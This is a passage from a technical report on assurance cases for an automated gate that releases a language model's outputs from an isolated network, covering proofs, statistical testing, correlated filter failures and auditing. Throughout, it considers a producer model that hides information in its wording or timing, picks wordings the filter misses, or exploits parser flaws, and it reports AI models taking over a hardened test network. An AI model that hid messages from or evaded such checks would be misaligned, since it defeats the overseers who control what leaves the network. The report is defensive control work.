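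Replacing the engineer with an automated gate therefore doesn't reduce the firm's ability to detect hidden information, but it removes the limit that her reading speed happened to place on volume. If she can read 100 answers of 1,000 tokens in a day, a producer that hides 0.1 bits per token can get at most 1.25 kilobytes past her. A gate that passes 10,000 such answers a day raises this to 125 kilobytes. Before replacing her, the firm should set a daily limit on how much the gate may release.

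## Evidence needed before a gate runs without per-item review

Besides a daily limit, the firm needs a structured written argument that the gate is good enough to run without the engineer's review. Safety and security specialists call this an assurance case. It gives evidence for each step of the argument that a system has a stated security property in a stated setting. The evidence available for a valve order is very different from that for a message about the benches, so the firm should write a separate case for each type of output.

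### The claim and its four parts

For bench advice, the firm might want to claim:

> With the current producer, secrets and networks, the gate releases fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the messages that would reveal confidential information, and the messages it releases can carry no more than an agreed number of bits of hidden information a day.

A secret could reach the office network in four ways. It could go around the gate. The gate could pass a message that the release rule forbids. The rule could permit a message that gives the secret away. Finally, a permitted message could carry the secret in its wording or timing. The case needs one sub-claim against each:

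| Sub-claim | Evidence that can support it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate cannot be bypassed | Proof that the kernel keeps partitions apart, inspection of cables and settings, penetration testing | Kernel developers, laboratories, site inspectors |
| The code does what the rule says | Proofs or complete checks for fixed forms, measured error rates for learned filters | Laboratories and the firm |
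| The rule captures what is sensitive | Separate judgements by several engineers on real answers | Only the firm |
| Leftover leakage is bounded | A count of the outputs that can pass, and a limit on volume | The gate's designer and the firm |

The case fails if any one of the four sub-claims is false, even if the evidence for the other three is good. This is easy to forget because the evidence is uneven. The firm can buy a kernel with a mathematical proof, but its belief that the order of the benches is harmless may rest on one conversation.

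A tester can compare the code that checks a valve order with a written rule, but the rule for prose exists largely as the engineer's judgement. A single test on messages she has labelled therefore has to support the claims about both the code and the rule.

### Common Criteria

Evidence about the code often starts with a certificate. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more evidence about how the developers built and checked the product.

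According to a summary by the seL4 project, which develops the small verified kernel that Daughety and colleagues used for their guard, the standard requires formal models only from EAL6 upward. These models are descriptions precise enough to support mathematical proof. At EAL7 the developer must write formal versions of the security policy, the functional specification and the design, and show formally that they correspond. But the developer can show informally that the running program matches the design. A coding mistake could therefore go undetected even at the highest level of evaluation, although evaluators also test the product and look for vulnerabilities.

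Certificates at these levels are rare and depend on the hardware. Heiser's *Verification and seL4* (2021) lists a Green Hills kernel that reached EAL6+ in 2008 on a fairly simple processor, and a kernel called ProvenCore that reached EAL7 in 2019. One project tried to carry the Green Hills certificate over to ordinary desktop computers. In 2010 the NSA concluded that evaluating separation kernels on such complex hardware was infeasible. According to Heiser, the agency then withdrew support for the requirements it had used for these kernels and stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above. If the firm sees a certificate in a brochure, it should check which processor the certificate covers.

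### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 proofs cover a lower level of the system than EAL7 requires, showing that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that on two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, the proofs also extend to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that the kernel stops one program from changing another's data, or learning from it, without authorisation. For the firm's pipeline, these proofs are the evidence that a parser under hostile control can't reach the outgoing link.

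The seL4 project's record supports the method. The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team finished the main proof in 2009, while developers have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs left out. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is informative because the same developers wrote both kinds of code.

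A gate built on seL4 would depend on the assumptions that seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

| The proofs assume or leave out | What the firm would have to establish |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code, in the ARM version, are correct | That someone has reviewed and tested them |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | The same, for the start-up code |
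| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Where the machine came from and who can touch it |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | That the drivers for such devices, often including network cards, are verified or confined |
| The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing | That something else limits timing channels |

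The proofs also apply only to certain configurations. For instance, confidentiality holds between domains that the kernel's scheduler keeps apart, but not between programs in the same domain. An administrator who put the parser and the transfer program in one domain would lose that guarantee, even if the verified code stayed the same.

According to the project, a list of assumptions is a strength because reviewers can focus on a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of code. That seems right, as long as someone at the firm works through the list.

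### Verified parsers

The parser needs its own evidence because it is the pipeline's most exposed stage. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a recent test of verified file-handling code. Ten AI agents had written a compression program called lean-zip in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They had also proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the same data.

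The blogger removed the proofs to hide that the code was verified, then had an AI agent attack it over a weekend. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, but no proof covered either component.

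The theorem itself would also be a poor fit for a gate. It describes files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker sends other files. For the valve order, the firm wants a theorem about every possible file $f$:

$$\mathrm{gate}(f) \in \{\text{hold},\ F_0,\ F_{10},\ \dots,\ F_{200}\}$$

Here $F_q$ is the single approved file that orders $q$ valves. This theorem is short enough for the purchasing manager to understand, and it holds no matter how malicious the producer is. It doesn't show that 40 was the right quantity this week; the approval program has to check that. No comparable theorem is available for bench advice, because nobody can write down the set of harmless messages.

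### Laboratory assessment and the baseline list

The US Defense Department requires its own kind of evaluation for cross-domain solutions. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), its organisations must normally choose a product from a baseline list. An NSA office now called the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO) keeps the list. The route to a working device has several steps:

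1. A certified laboratory checks that the product functions properly and meets the security requirements.
2. The NSA carries out or oversees penetration testing, in which testers look for unknown weaknesses and try to defeat the product's defences.
3. The developer fixes all high-risk findings.
4. Assessors examine the device where it will operate, including its settings and the security of its surroundings.
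5. Officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for the system concerned and for the department as a whole.
6. Staff review the security controls every year, and inspectors visit at least once every three years.

According to Adam, a full laboratory assessment tests every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. A delta assessment tests what has changed since the previous assessment, and a regression assessment tests the repairs. He expects building a new cross-domain solution to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, and he recommends buying a listed product where possible.

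The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) lets Army organisations request only products that the NCDSMO has approved. According to the policy, the list of approved products is on SIPRNET, the US military's network for Secret information, so a private firm can't simply look it up. Vendors announce their listings, though. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline Product List for Cross-Domain Data Sharing* relays a company's statement that its product joined the list after passing a laboratory assessment.

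A listed product would give the firm better evidence against bypass and coding errors than the firm could produce itself. However, the listing doesn't cover the rules, which the customer supplies. Adam notes that an organisation can often use an existing product with new rule sets or schemas. He also lists rule-set testing as a separate activity, but a tester can only check a rule set against written requirements. If the firm's schema allowed a remark field, a device that worked perfectly would still release "bench 1 seal failed at 38 bar".

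Even with its evaluations, the Defense Department's policy still requires a process for reliable human review wherever a device's limitations make review necessary. It also requires that the people who originate the information be trained and that records trace each transfer back to them.

### Evidence that the rule is right

Only the firm can show that its rule protects its secrets. To build an answer key, the firm would have two engineers judge the same answers separately, but both already know what failed. As a further test, it could give colleagues from another department, who don't know, its public brochures and a month of released answers, and ask them which of the eight prototypes had failed.

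Guessing would succeed one time in eight. If the readers do much better, the rule permits too much, even if each message looked harmless on its own. The firm would need to repeat the test with different months or invented failures, because twenty people reading the same messages will tend to reach the same conclusion. A poor result from the readers is weaker evidence than a good one, because they may know less than a competitor who has followed the firm for years.

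### The rule of three

Suppose the rule is settled and the firm wants to measure how often a learned filter breaks it. Let $p$ be the filter's true miss rate, the share of forbidden messages that it passes. If the firm tests $n$ forbidden messages independently, the chance that the filter stops them all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest $p$ for which a clean result would still have at least a 5 per cent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

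$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the filter's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 if the filter stops every one of about 30,000 forbidden test messages.

A single miss makes the same claim much more expensive. The firm then has to consider the chance of at most one miss, which for large $n$ and small $p$ is about $e^{-np}(1+np)$. This falls to 0.05 when $np$ is about 4.74, so the firm needs about 47,000 messages:

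| Misses in the test | Forbidden messages needed to claim under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The firm has to choose the size of its test beforehand. If it kept adding messages after each miss until the figures looked good, the bound would no longer hold with 95 per cent confidence.

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it appears. When Wang and colleagues gave their agents correct lists of permitted audiences, none of 48 outputs leaked, but by the same calculation the true leak rate could still be about 6 per cent.

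#### Where 30,000 forbidden messages would come from

The trials have to be forbidden messages. Watching 30,000 ordinary messages cross without a false release would give the firm much weaker evidence. If one message in a hundred breaks the rule, as the firm assumes, only about 300 of them would have tested the filter, which limits the miss rate to about 1 per cent. At that rate, with 100 forbidden messages a month, the firm would expect one false release a month. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it would expect one in about eight years.

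The producer would take 25 years to write 30,000 forbidden messages in normal work, so the firm would have to create most of them. An engineer who could check 100 a day would need 300 working days. If she mislabels a few harmless messages as forbidden and the filter correctly passes them, the test wrongly counts them as misses, and someone has to settle each of these cases.

A language model could write the test messages quickly by rewording a smaller set of secrets, but reworded versions of one secret aren't independent trials. Suppose the firm makes 100 versions of each of 300 secrets. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent messages is

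$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each secret, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the results for versions of one secret go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 30,000 messages count as about 2,750, and the bound rises to about 1 in 900. With $\rho = 1$, they count as 300 and the bound is 1 per cent.

Long before language models, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't measure the reliability demanded of software on which lives depend. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion trials would take three billion successes. The firm's target of 1 in 10,000 is much less demanding, so testing it is possible but costly.

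### A producer that selects its outputs

The rule of three also assumes that future messages resemble the test messages. This may be true if the producer is careless, but not if it chooses its messages based on what the filter does.

Suppose the filter misses 1 in 10,000 wordings of some secret. A producer that ignores the filter gets about one forbidden message in 10,000 past it, but a producer that has found a missed wording can succeed every time. The filter's test results would very likely be the same in both cases, so the firm can't use them to determine which rate to expect. A producer that could try 10,000 independent drafts against an accurate copy of the filter would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a wording that works.

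The producer can come to favour wordings that pass the filter without anyone intending it. If the firm fine-tuned the producer on messages that the gate had released, training would reinforce the wordings in those messages, including any released by mistake. A larger share of the producer's messages could then use wordings that the filter misses, even though neither the filter nor the secrets had changed.

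Adversarial testing addresses this by letting people or programs search for failures. Its results describe the effort spent and the failures found, such as "four specialists with the filter's source code found two wordings that passed in 500 hours, and we have since fixed both." The firm can use this result to repair faults, compare two versions of the filter under the same conditions, and judge roughly how much effort a successful attack would take. It can't calculate an error rate from the 500 hours, and, as with the tests of Anthropic's classifiers, the result depends on who searched.

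The result is more useful if the testers have every advantage the producer could have, and some it lacks. They should know the rule, see the filter's scores and have unlimited attempts on a copy of the filter. If they still fail, the firm has some grounds to expect that a producer with two attempts and no feedback would fail too, unless it is much more capable than the testers.

If the list of possible outputs is short, the firm can check every one, such as all 21 order forms or all 50 pairs of approved questions and answers. How the producer chooses among them then matters only because the choice itself can carry a few bits of information. For prose, the claim of 1 in 10,000 also assumes that the producer does not select for the filter's mistakes, and any support for that assumption has to come from evidence about the producer.

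### Two filters that miss the same things

A cheaper way to reach 1 in 10,000 seems to be to use two filters, each of which misses 1 per cent. The firm could support each figure with about 300 forbidden messages and multiply the two, but as with the pipeline's redundant filters, the product is right only if they fail independently. The general formula, for filters $A$ and $B$, is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

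The last term is $B$'s miss rate on the messages that $A$ missed. If it is 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the pair misses 1 in 1,000, ten times as many as the firm claimed.

The filters don't need to share any code for this to happen. Some messages may just be harder than others. Suppose 90 per cent of forbidden messages are easy, and each filter misses 0.1 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent only hint at a secret, and each filter misses 9.1 per cent of them. Each filter then misses 1 per cent overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, together they miss

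$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083$$

or about 1 in 1,200.

#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic evidence that independent work produces shared mistakes is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the results hides any one team's errors. The paper tested whether the teams' errors were independent.

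Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program.

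The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 127 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together much more often than average. One version from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a version from California failed on all of those cases too. If their errors had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once. Many other pairs never failed together, so the average is a poor guide to any two particular programs.

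The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different arrangements. The researchers suggest that testing may remove occasional individual mistakes but leave the shared misunderstandings.

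Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far, because they had studied one small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that the gain from multiple versions might be smaller than independence predicts, not that the method was useless. Supporters of the method objected to the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

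The question has become practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. The firm could produce ten term filters within hours. If one model wrote them all, there is little reason to expect their mistakes to be less related than those in programs written by students at two universities.

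The firm has to test its two filters together on the same messages and count how many pass both to find the true figure. To show a joint rate below 1 in 10,000, it again needs about 30,000 forbidden messages with none getting through. Adding a filter can make the gate better, but it doesn't reduce the number of test messages needed. Only assuming that the filters fail independently does, and Butler and Finelli argued that at very high reliability neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify that assumption.

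### When evidence expires

All of this evidence describes the gate and its surroundings on the day of the test. Different changes undermine different parts of it:

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A new producer model | Error rates and adversarial tests based on the old model's messages | Proofs about the kernel, and checks that only listed outputs can pass |
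| New secrets | Error rates, term lists and judgements about which outputs are harmless | Proofs and format checks |
| A new type of output | The rule, schema, filters, error rates and leakage limit for that type | Evidence that the kernel keeps partitions apart |
| AI systems that are better at finding software flaws | Penetration tests, fuzzing results and a record of no known flaws | Proofs, as far as their assumptions hold |

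Even a complete check can become outdated when there are new secrets to protect. The firm may have approved "3, then 1" as harmless in a month when nothing had failed. After the failure on bench 1, the gate will still pass only listed answers, but that answer now reveals secret information.

US policy requires a fresh laboratory assessment of the affected controls for a new filter or a significant change to a device's security settings. This rule suits learned filters poorly, because a firm might retrain its filter whenever the firm's secrets change, and each retrained version is in effect a new filter. The firm would need a standard set of tests that it can run within hours of each retraining.

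#### Better attackers

The last row of the table is the hardest to plan for, because the evidence loses value even though nothing at the firm has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how quickly this is happening by estimating the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models substantially exceeded both trends.

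At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks would become about six times as long in a year, and about 200 times as long in the three years that may pass between US site inspections. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI warned that no single benchmark result is a precise measure of capability, and that AISI's longest tasks had become too easy for the newest models.

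A later result shows that a clean test can abruptly lose its value when newer models arrive. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a company that had tested the network only with that model would have seen no takeovers. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

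AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had no security staff to respond to the attack. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test also didn't involve a guard. It is relevant to the claim that nobody can bypass the gate, particularly if the gate relies on ordinary servers and administrators' accounts, but it did not test whether a filter recognises a secret.

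Access to the strongest models gives a defender only a short lead. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found in July 2026 that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. If the firm tests its gate with the best closed model on the day that model is released, it may have about that long to fix any weaknesses it finds before attackers can run a similar model without restrictions.

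Ordinary code isn't necessarily secure just because it is old, either. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that AI-assisted searches found flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that people had overlooked for 25 to 27 years. The firm's signing program may well depend on such a library.

When the firm upgrades its producer model, the new model may be better at finding flaws than the one used in the last penetration test. It sits on the isolated network, where the parser reads every file the model writes. The firm should therefore repeat the penetration test with the new model before connecting it to the gate.

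The need to repair a gate quickly can conflict with the need to review the change. The UK official advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, whereas the US policy requires a board to review and approve changes to an operational cross-domain solution in advance. A hurried repair could introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The conflict is easier to manage with a small gate for fixed forms, because the firm can stop releases, repair the code and rerun every check the same day while the purchasing clerk places orders by telephone.

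## Choosing between automatic release and human review, and running the gate

If each type of output needs its own assurance case, the firm also has to decide separately how to handle each flow. A flow is one type of output that one producer sends to one consumer for one purpose. Valve orders and bench advice are different flows, even though the same model writes both.

### Sorting the flows

The firm can assign a flow to automatic release, automatic release with sampled checks, human review of held items, human review of every item, or no release. It can choose by answering these questions in order:

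1. Does a law, contract or policy forbid the flow? If so, the answer is no release.
2. Can a program check the whole output against a short list or an independent figure? If a trusted program determines the answer, the gate can release it automatically. If the producer chooses from a list, automatic release with sampled checks is enough, unless the choice could carry a secret that matters. In that case the firm treats the output like prose and goes on to the next question.
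3. Might the producer work against the gate? If so, the firm needs a limit on volume as well as human review of every item, because reviewers can't see hidden information. If the secret is small enough to fit under any workable limit, the answer is no release.
4. How much damage would one false release do, and could the firm undo it? Serious or permanent damage calls for human review of every item. If the damage is moderate and mostly reversible, people need to review only held items. If it is slight, sampled checks are enough.
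5. Do the reviewers have time for this volume? If not, the firm should send fewer outputs, turn some of them into forms, or stop the flow.

The answer to the last question is never a reason to treat a flow less carefully. A backlog shows that the firm is short of reviewers, but it is no evidence that the messages are safe.

The firm can sometimes undo a release by changing a leaked password or deleting a file from a colleague's mailbox before she opens it. It can't undo a release once a competitor has learned from it which prototype failed.

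| Flow | What decides it | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly valve order | The stock program fixes the number | Automatic release |
| Answers to ten approved questions | Staff have read all 50 pairs, and the choice among them gives away little | Automatic release with sampled checks |
| Meeting summaries for the firm's own purchasing staff | Prose, but the damage is moderate and staff can delete a summary | Human review of held items |
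| Bench advice for the agent | Prose, with serious damage that nobody can undo | Human review of every item |
| Supplier contracts | Confidentiality agreements forbid it | No release |

The assignment for bench advice assumes that the producer is at worst careless. If the firm came to doubt this, it would have to stop the flow under the third question. Adding reviewers would not help, because the identity of the failed prototype takes only 3 bits and fits in any message.

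### A day with 20,000 outputs

Suppose a larger organisation's producer writes 20,000 outputs a day, of which 20 break the release rule. Reviewers take three minutes per output and miss 20 per cent of the forbidden outputs. A filter misses 5 per cent of them and holds 2 per cent of the harmless outputs. All these numbers are assumptions.

If people read everything, they release 4 forbidden items and spend 1,000 hours a day. The filter alone releases 1 forbidden item and holds the other 19, along with about 400 harmless items. Reading the 420 or so held items takes 21 hours.

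Whether the filter is better on both counts depends on what the reviewers may do with the held items. If one reviewer can release an item, and she again misses 20 per cent of the forbidden ones, 3.8 of the 19 get through. Adding the 1 that the filter missed makes 4.8, which is worse than human review alone.

| Arrangement | Forbidden items released per day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 4 | 1,000 |
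| Filter decides, and its holds are final | 1 | None |
| Filter decides, but one reviewer may release a held item | 4.8 | 21 |
| Filter decides, but two reviewers together may release a held item | 1.8 | 41 |
| Filter holds are final, and people read everything else | 0.2 | 979 |

The third arrangement does worse than people alone for any imperfect filter, as long as reviewers miss the same share of held items as of all items. Let $f$ be the filter's miss rate and $r$ the reviewers'. The share of forbidden items released is $f + (1-f)r$ with the filter and $r$ without it. The difference is

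$$f + (1-f)r - r = f(1-r)$$

which is positive unless the filter is perfect or the reviewers miss everything. The filter gives each forbidden item a chance to pass without review, and the reviewers then give those it caught a second chance.

Reviewers might do better on held items because about 1 in 22 is forbidden, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all outputs, and reviewers have more time for each. To match human review alone, they would have to miss less than 15.8 per cent of the forbidden items in the queue. But they may start to treat the filter's holds as noise, since most are false alarms.

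The organisation should therefore control the power to release a held item more tightly than the power to hold one. Anyone could be allowed to hold an item, but releasing one against the filter's decision should take two people who judge it separately. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of forbidden items and their errors are independent, they release 0.76 of the 19 forbidden items. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, they release 1.9, which brings the total to 2.9, still below 4.

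Never releasing held outputs is safer, but it blocks 400 harmless ones a day. Some of these could be sent as fixed forms instead. For others, an authorised person could write a new message in her own words. This removes the producer's wording, but the new message's meaning still needs to be checked.

Other assumptions change the comparison:

| Change to the example | People alone | Filter, holds final | Filter, one reviewer may release | Hours on held items |
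|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 21 |
| Filter misses 20% | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 21 |
| Filter misses 50% | 4 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Reviewers miss 5% | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 21 |
| Filter wrongly holds 10% | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 101 |
| Reviewers spend ten minutes on each held item and miss 10% of the forbidden ones | 4 | 1 | 2.9 | 70 |

The 50 per cent row might describe a producer that has adapted to the filter. In that case, the figure of 4 for people alone is probably too favourable, because such a producer could adapt to the reviewers too.

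Even at the best figure for the filter alone, one forbidden release a day, it would let through 365 a year. That may be tolerable for meeting summaries. If a single forbidden release could ruin the organisation, neither this filter nor these reviewers are good enough, and the organisation has to change what it sends.

### How existing rules divide the work

New Zealand already has different rules for different types of output. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) prescribes automatic checks of markings, data types and ranges for highly formatted text. For other text, a "human trusted source" should assess the classification where software can't determine it. The document doesn't explain how the automatic checks fit with New Zealand's requirement that designated personnel authorise every export. Perhaps an official can approve a class of formatted messages in advance, but an agency would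 have to ask.

The two kinds of text have similar requirements in practice. GCSB's *Data Transfers* (2025) says the requirements are lighter for text with no free-text fields, but its mandatory list for other data adds only a limit on data types. Keyword checks, size limits and monitoring for unusual use apply to both.

The *National Information Assurance Manual*, another government rulebook, allows an agency to export data either by following an approved procedure or by having its information security manager approve each export. The first option is a legal basis for automatic release, though the manual also requires label and keyword checks.

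Australian policy lets a verified system authorise exports from Secret networks, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) lists the latest rewording of that rule among edits that did not alter its intent. But the same changes recommend that AI applications require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. Until September, these applications only had to flag risky actions that the organisation had defined. An agency that let an AI system approve exports would have to argue that a single export is neither sensitive nor high-impact. That may be possible for a valve order but would be hard for bench advice.

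The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is closest to the filter-first arrangement in the example. People review only data that the automated detector has quarantined, either because it flagged the data or because it could not process it. Depending on staff time and the number of false alarms, they may review all the quarantined data or a sample large enough to check that detection works.

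This rule covers incoming data, which might poison or manipulate an organisation's AI models, so it is not a precedent for releasing outputs without review. According to the draft, the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. For outgoing data, the draft relies on the hardware cap, supported by bandwidth accounting and monitoring for hidden messages. If the firm applied the incoming rule to its outputs, sampling quarantined items would let it find false holds but not check what the filter had passed.

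The example suggests that the rules for overruling a filter should be stricter than they are. GCSB lets a trusted source other than the originator release a suspicious item without a second opinion. In the example, this arrangement released 4.8 forbidden items a day.

### AI outputs from classified networks

In 2025, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it was publishing AI-generated intelligence products, each with a standard notice reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense that, according to the agency's director, "no human hands" took part in applying the notice or sending out the products. This is the clearest recent case of automatic release, but it is not evidence that a gate can lower an output's classification, because the director was describing distribution, which can take place entirely among readers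 with the right clearance.

Other published work consists of plans and advice. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, describes automated multilevel security as a priority in the US Air Force's AI strategy. Nextgov's opinion piece *Bridging the gap* (2025) proposes using cross-domain solutions to share classified AI capabilities with partners. Federal News Network's commentary *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) recommends keeping models inside the protected network so that prompts and outputs never cross an uncontrolled boundary. The US Information Security Oversight Office issued guidance in March 2026 on handling classified information with AI (ISOO, 2026).

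No public account from these two years seems to describe a gate that sends a language model's prose from a classified network to a less classified one without human review. Such gates may exist in secret, but the firm can't learn from their error rates.

### Auditing released items

Once a gate runs unattended, the operator needs to notice if it gets worse. The obvious check is to have people read a random sample of what it released. For highly formatted text, GCSB requires a full or partial audit of the event logs at least monthly. For other data, an agency that doesn't audit the complete transfer logs every month must audit random subsets each week, though neither rule specifies a sample size.

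Suppose that in the example, with holds final, the filter deteriorates from missing 5 per cent of forbidden items to missing half. It then releases 10 a day instead of 1, or about 1 in 2,000 released items. Let $q$ be this rate and $d$ the share of forbidden items that an auditor recognises. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one takes a sample of

$$n \approx \frac{3}{dq}$$

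With $d = 0.8$, this is 7,500 items, or 375 hours of reading. Auditors who read 200 items a day would need more than five weeks, during which the gate would release about 375 forbidden items.

Finding one forbidden item would not prove much either, because a sample of 7,500 would contain at least one about 26 per cent of the time even if the filter had not deteriorated. If the operator waits for two before raising the alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to about 8 per cent, but the sample has to grow to nearly 12,000.

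Random sampling requires checking many released items because forbidden ones are rare among them. The operator can get a faster warning by running known forbidden messages through an exact copy of the filter that has no outgoing link. With 100 test messages a day, about 5 should pass in normal operation and about 50 after the deterioration, so one day is enough to detect the change. The test covers only the kinds of secret that someone thought to include.

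Reading the held items can also give warning that the filter has deteriorated. Reviewers should recognise about 15 forbidden items a day while the filter works normally and about 8 after it deteriorates, or 76 and 40 over a five-day week. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the producer may have started to write fewer forbidden messages, so someone has to look into the cause.

Auditors can also concentrate on released items that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose 80 per cent of the missed items are among the 1,000 highest-scoring released items each day. After the deterioration, 8 of those 1,000 are forbidden, and a sample of about 470 has a 95 per cent chance of revealing one. Reviewing that sample takes 23 hours instead of 375. But a hostile producer would try to make forbidden items score low, so the operator should also keep auditing a small random sample of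 all released items.

### A running record for each consumer

Before each release, the gate has to check a record of everything the consumer has already received, because several answers together can reveal a secret that no single answer does.

For the failed prototype, the record could list the candidates that a well-informed outsider would still consider possible. The list starts with all eight. Releasing "Bench 1 is free for the next two weeks" narrows it to A, B, C and D. Releasing the order for steel valves as well would narrow it to A and B. If the firm requires at least three candidates to remain, the gate holds the valve order, although the same order would have been fine a day earlier.

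The record is useful only if the gate can distinguish between consumers. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every AI agent its own identity and keeping a register of each agent's owner, purpose, tools, permissions and data sources. The firm could use such a register to find agents that share a mailbox or memory store and treat them as one consumer.

Entries in the record should not expire after a set time, because the consumer may have kept every answer. The firm can delete an entry once its secret is public or no longer matters. The record shows which secrets are nearly exposed, so it belongs on the isolated network and should carry the highest label of anything it describes.

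A separate log should support investigations. The Australian Signals Directorate says transfer logs should record who authorised a transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. For an automated gate, the log should record "who" as the version of the rule that passed the item and the official who approved that version. The Directorate also recommends verifying the logs for Secret and Top Secret systems in full every month. At 20,000 outputs a day, that is 600,000 entries a month, so a program would have to check that each has a valid approval and signature, and people could investigate the exceptions.

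### Changing the rules

A bad change to the gate's rules can release thousands of items, while a reviewer's mistake releases only one. In the earlier example of a learned classifier, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase false releases from 10 to 20 a month, and the person making the change might notice only a shorter queue.

The firm can require two people to approve any change that lets more through, and let either of them tighten the rules alone. The SL5 draft uses dual authorisation for sensitive commands and repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Before a looser rule takes effect, the firm should run it on the past month's held items and have its engineer read everything that would now pass. If there are too many to read, the change is probably too broad.

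The producer should have no part in writing the rules. The Australian changes recommend that external content an AI agent retrieves be unable to alter security policies or human approval requirements. The same restriction makes sense for the producer's own suggestions, since any change it proposes would affect what it can send.

### The official who accepts the risk

Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. In its guidance for executives, the Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to assign clear responsibility for gateway security and make sure leaders understand the risks. The firm should name one official who can stop the gate and who doesn't depend on it to meet a delivery target.

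The approval should state how many errors to expect, for example "We expect about one forbidden meeting summary a day to reach purchasing staff", so that the official knows what she is accepting. "The filter is highly accurate" is too vague for that. The approval should also state the permitted volume, the producer model it covers and an expiry date. If the firm replaces the model, she has to decide again.

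### After a leak

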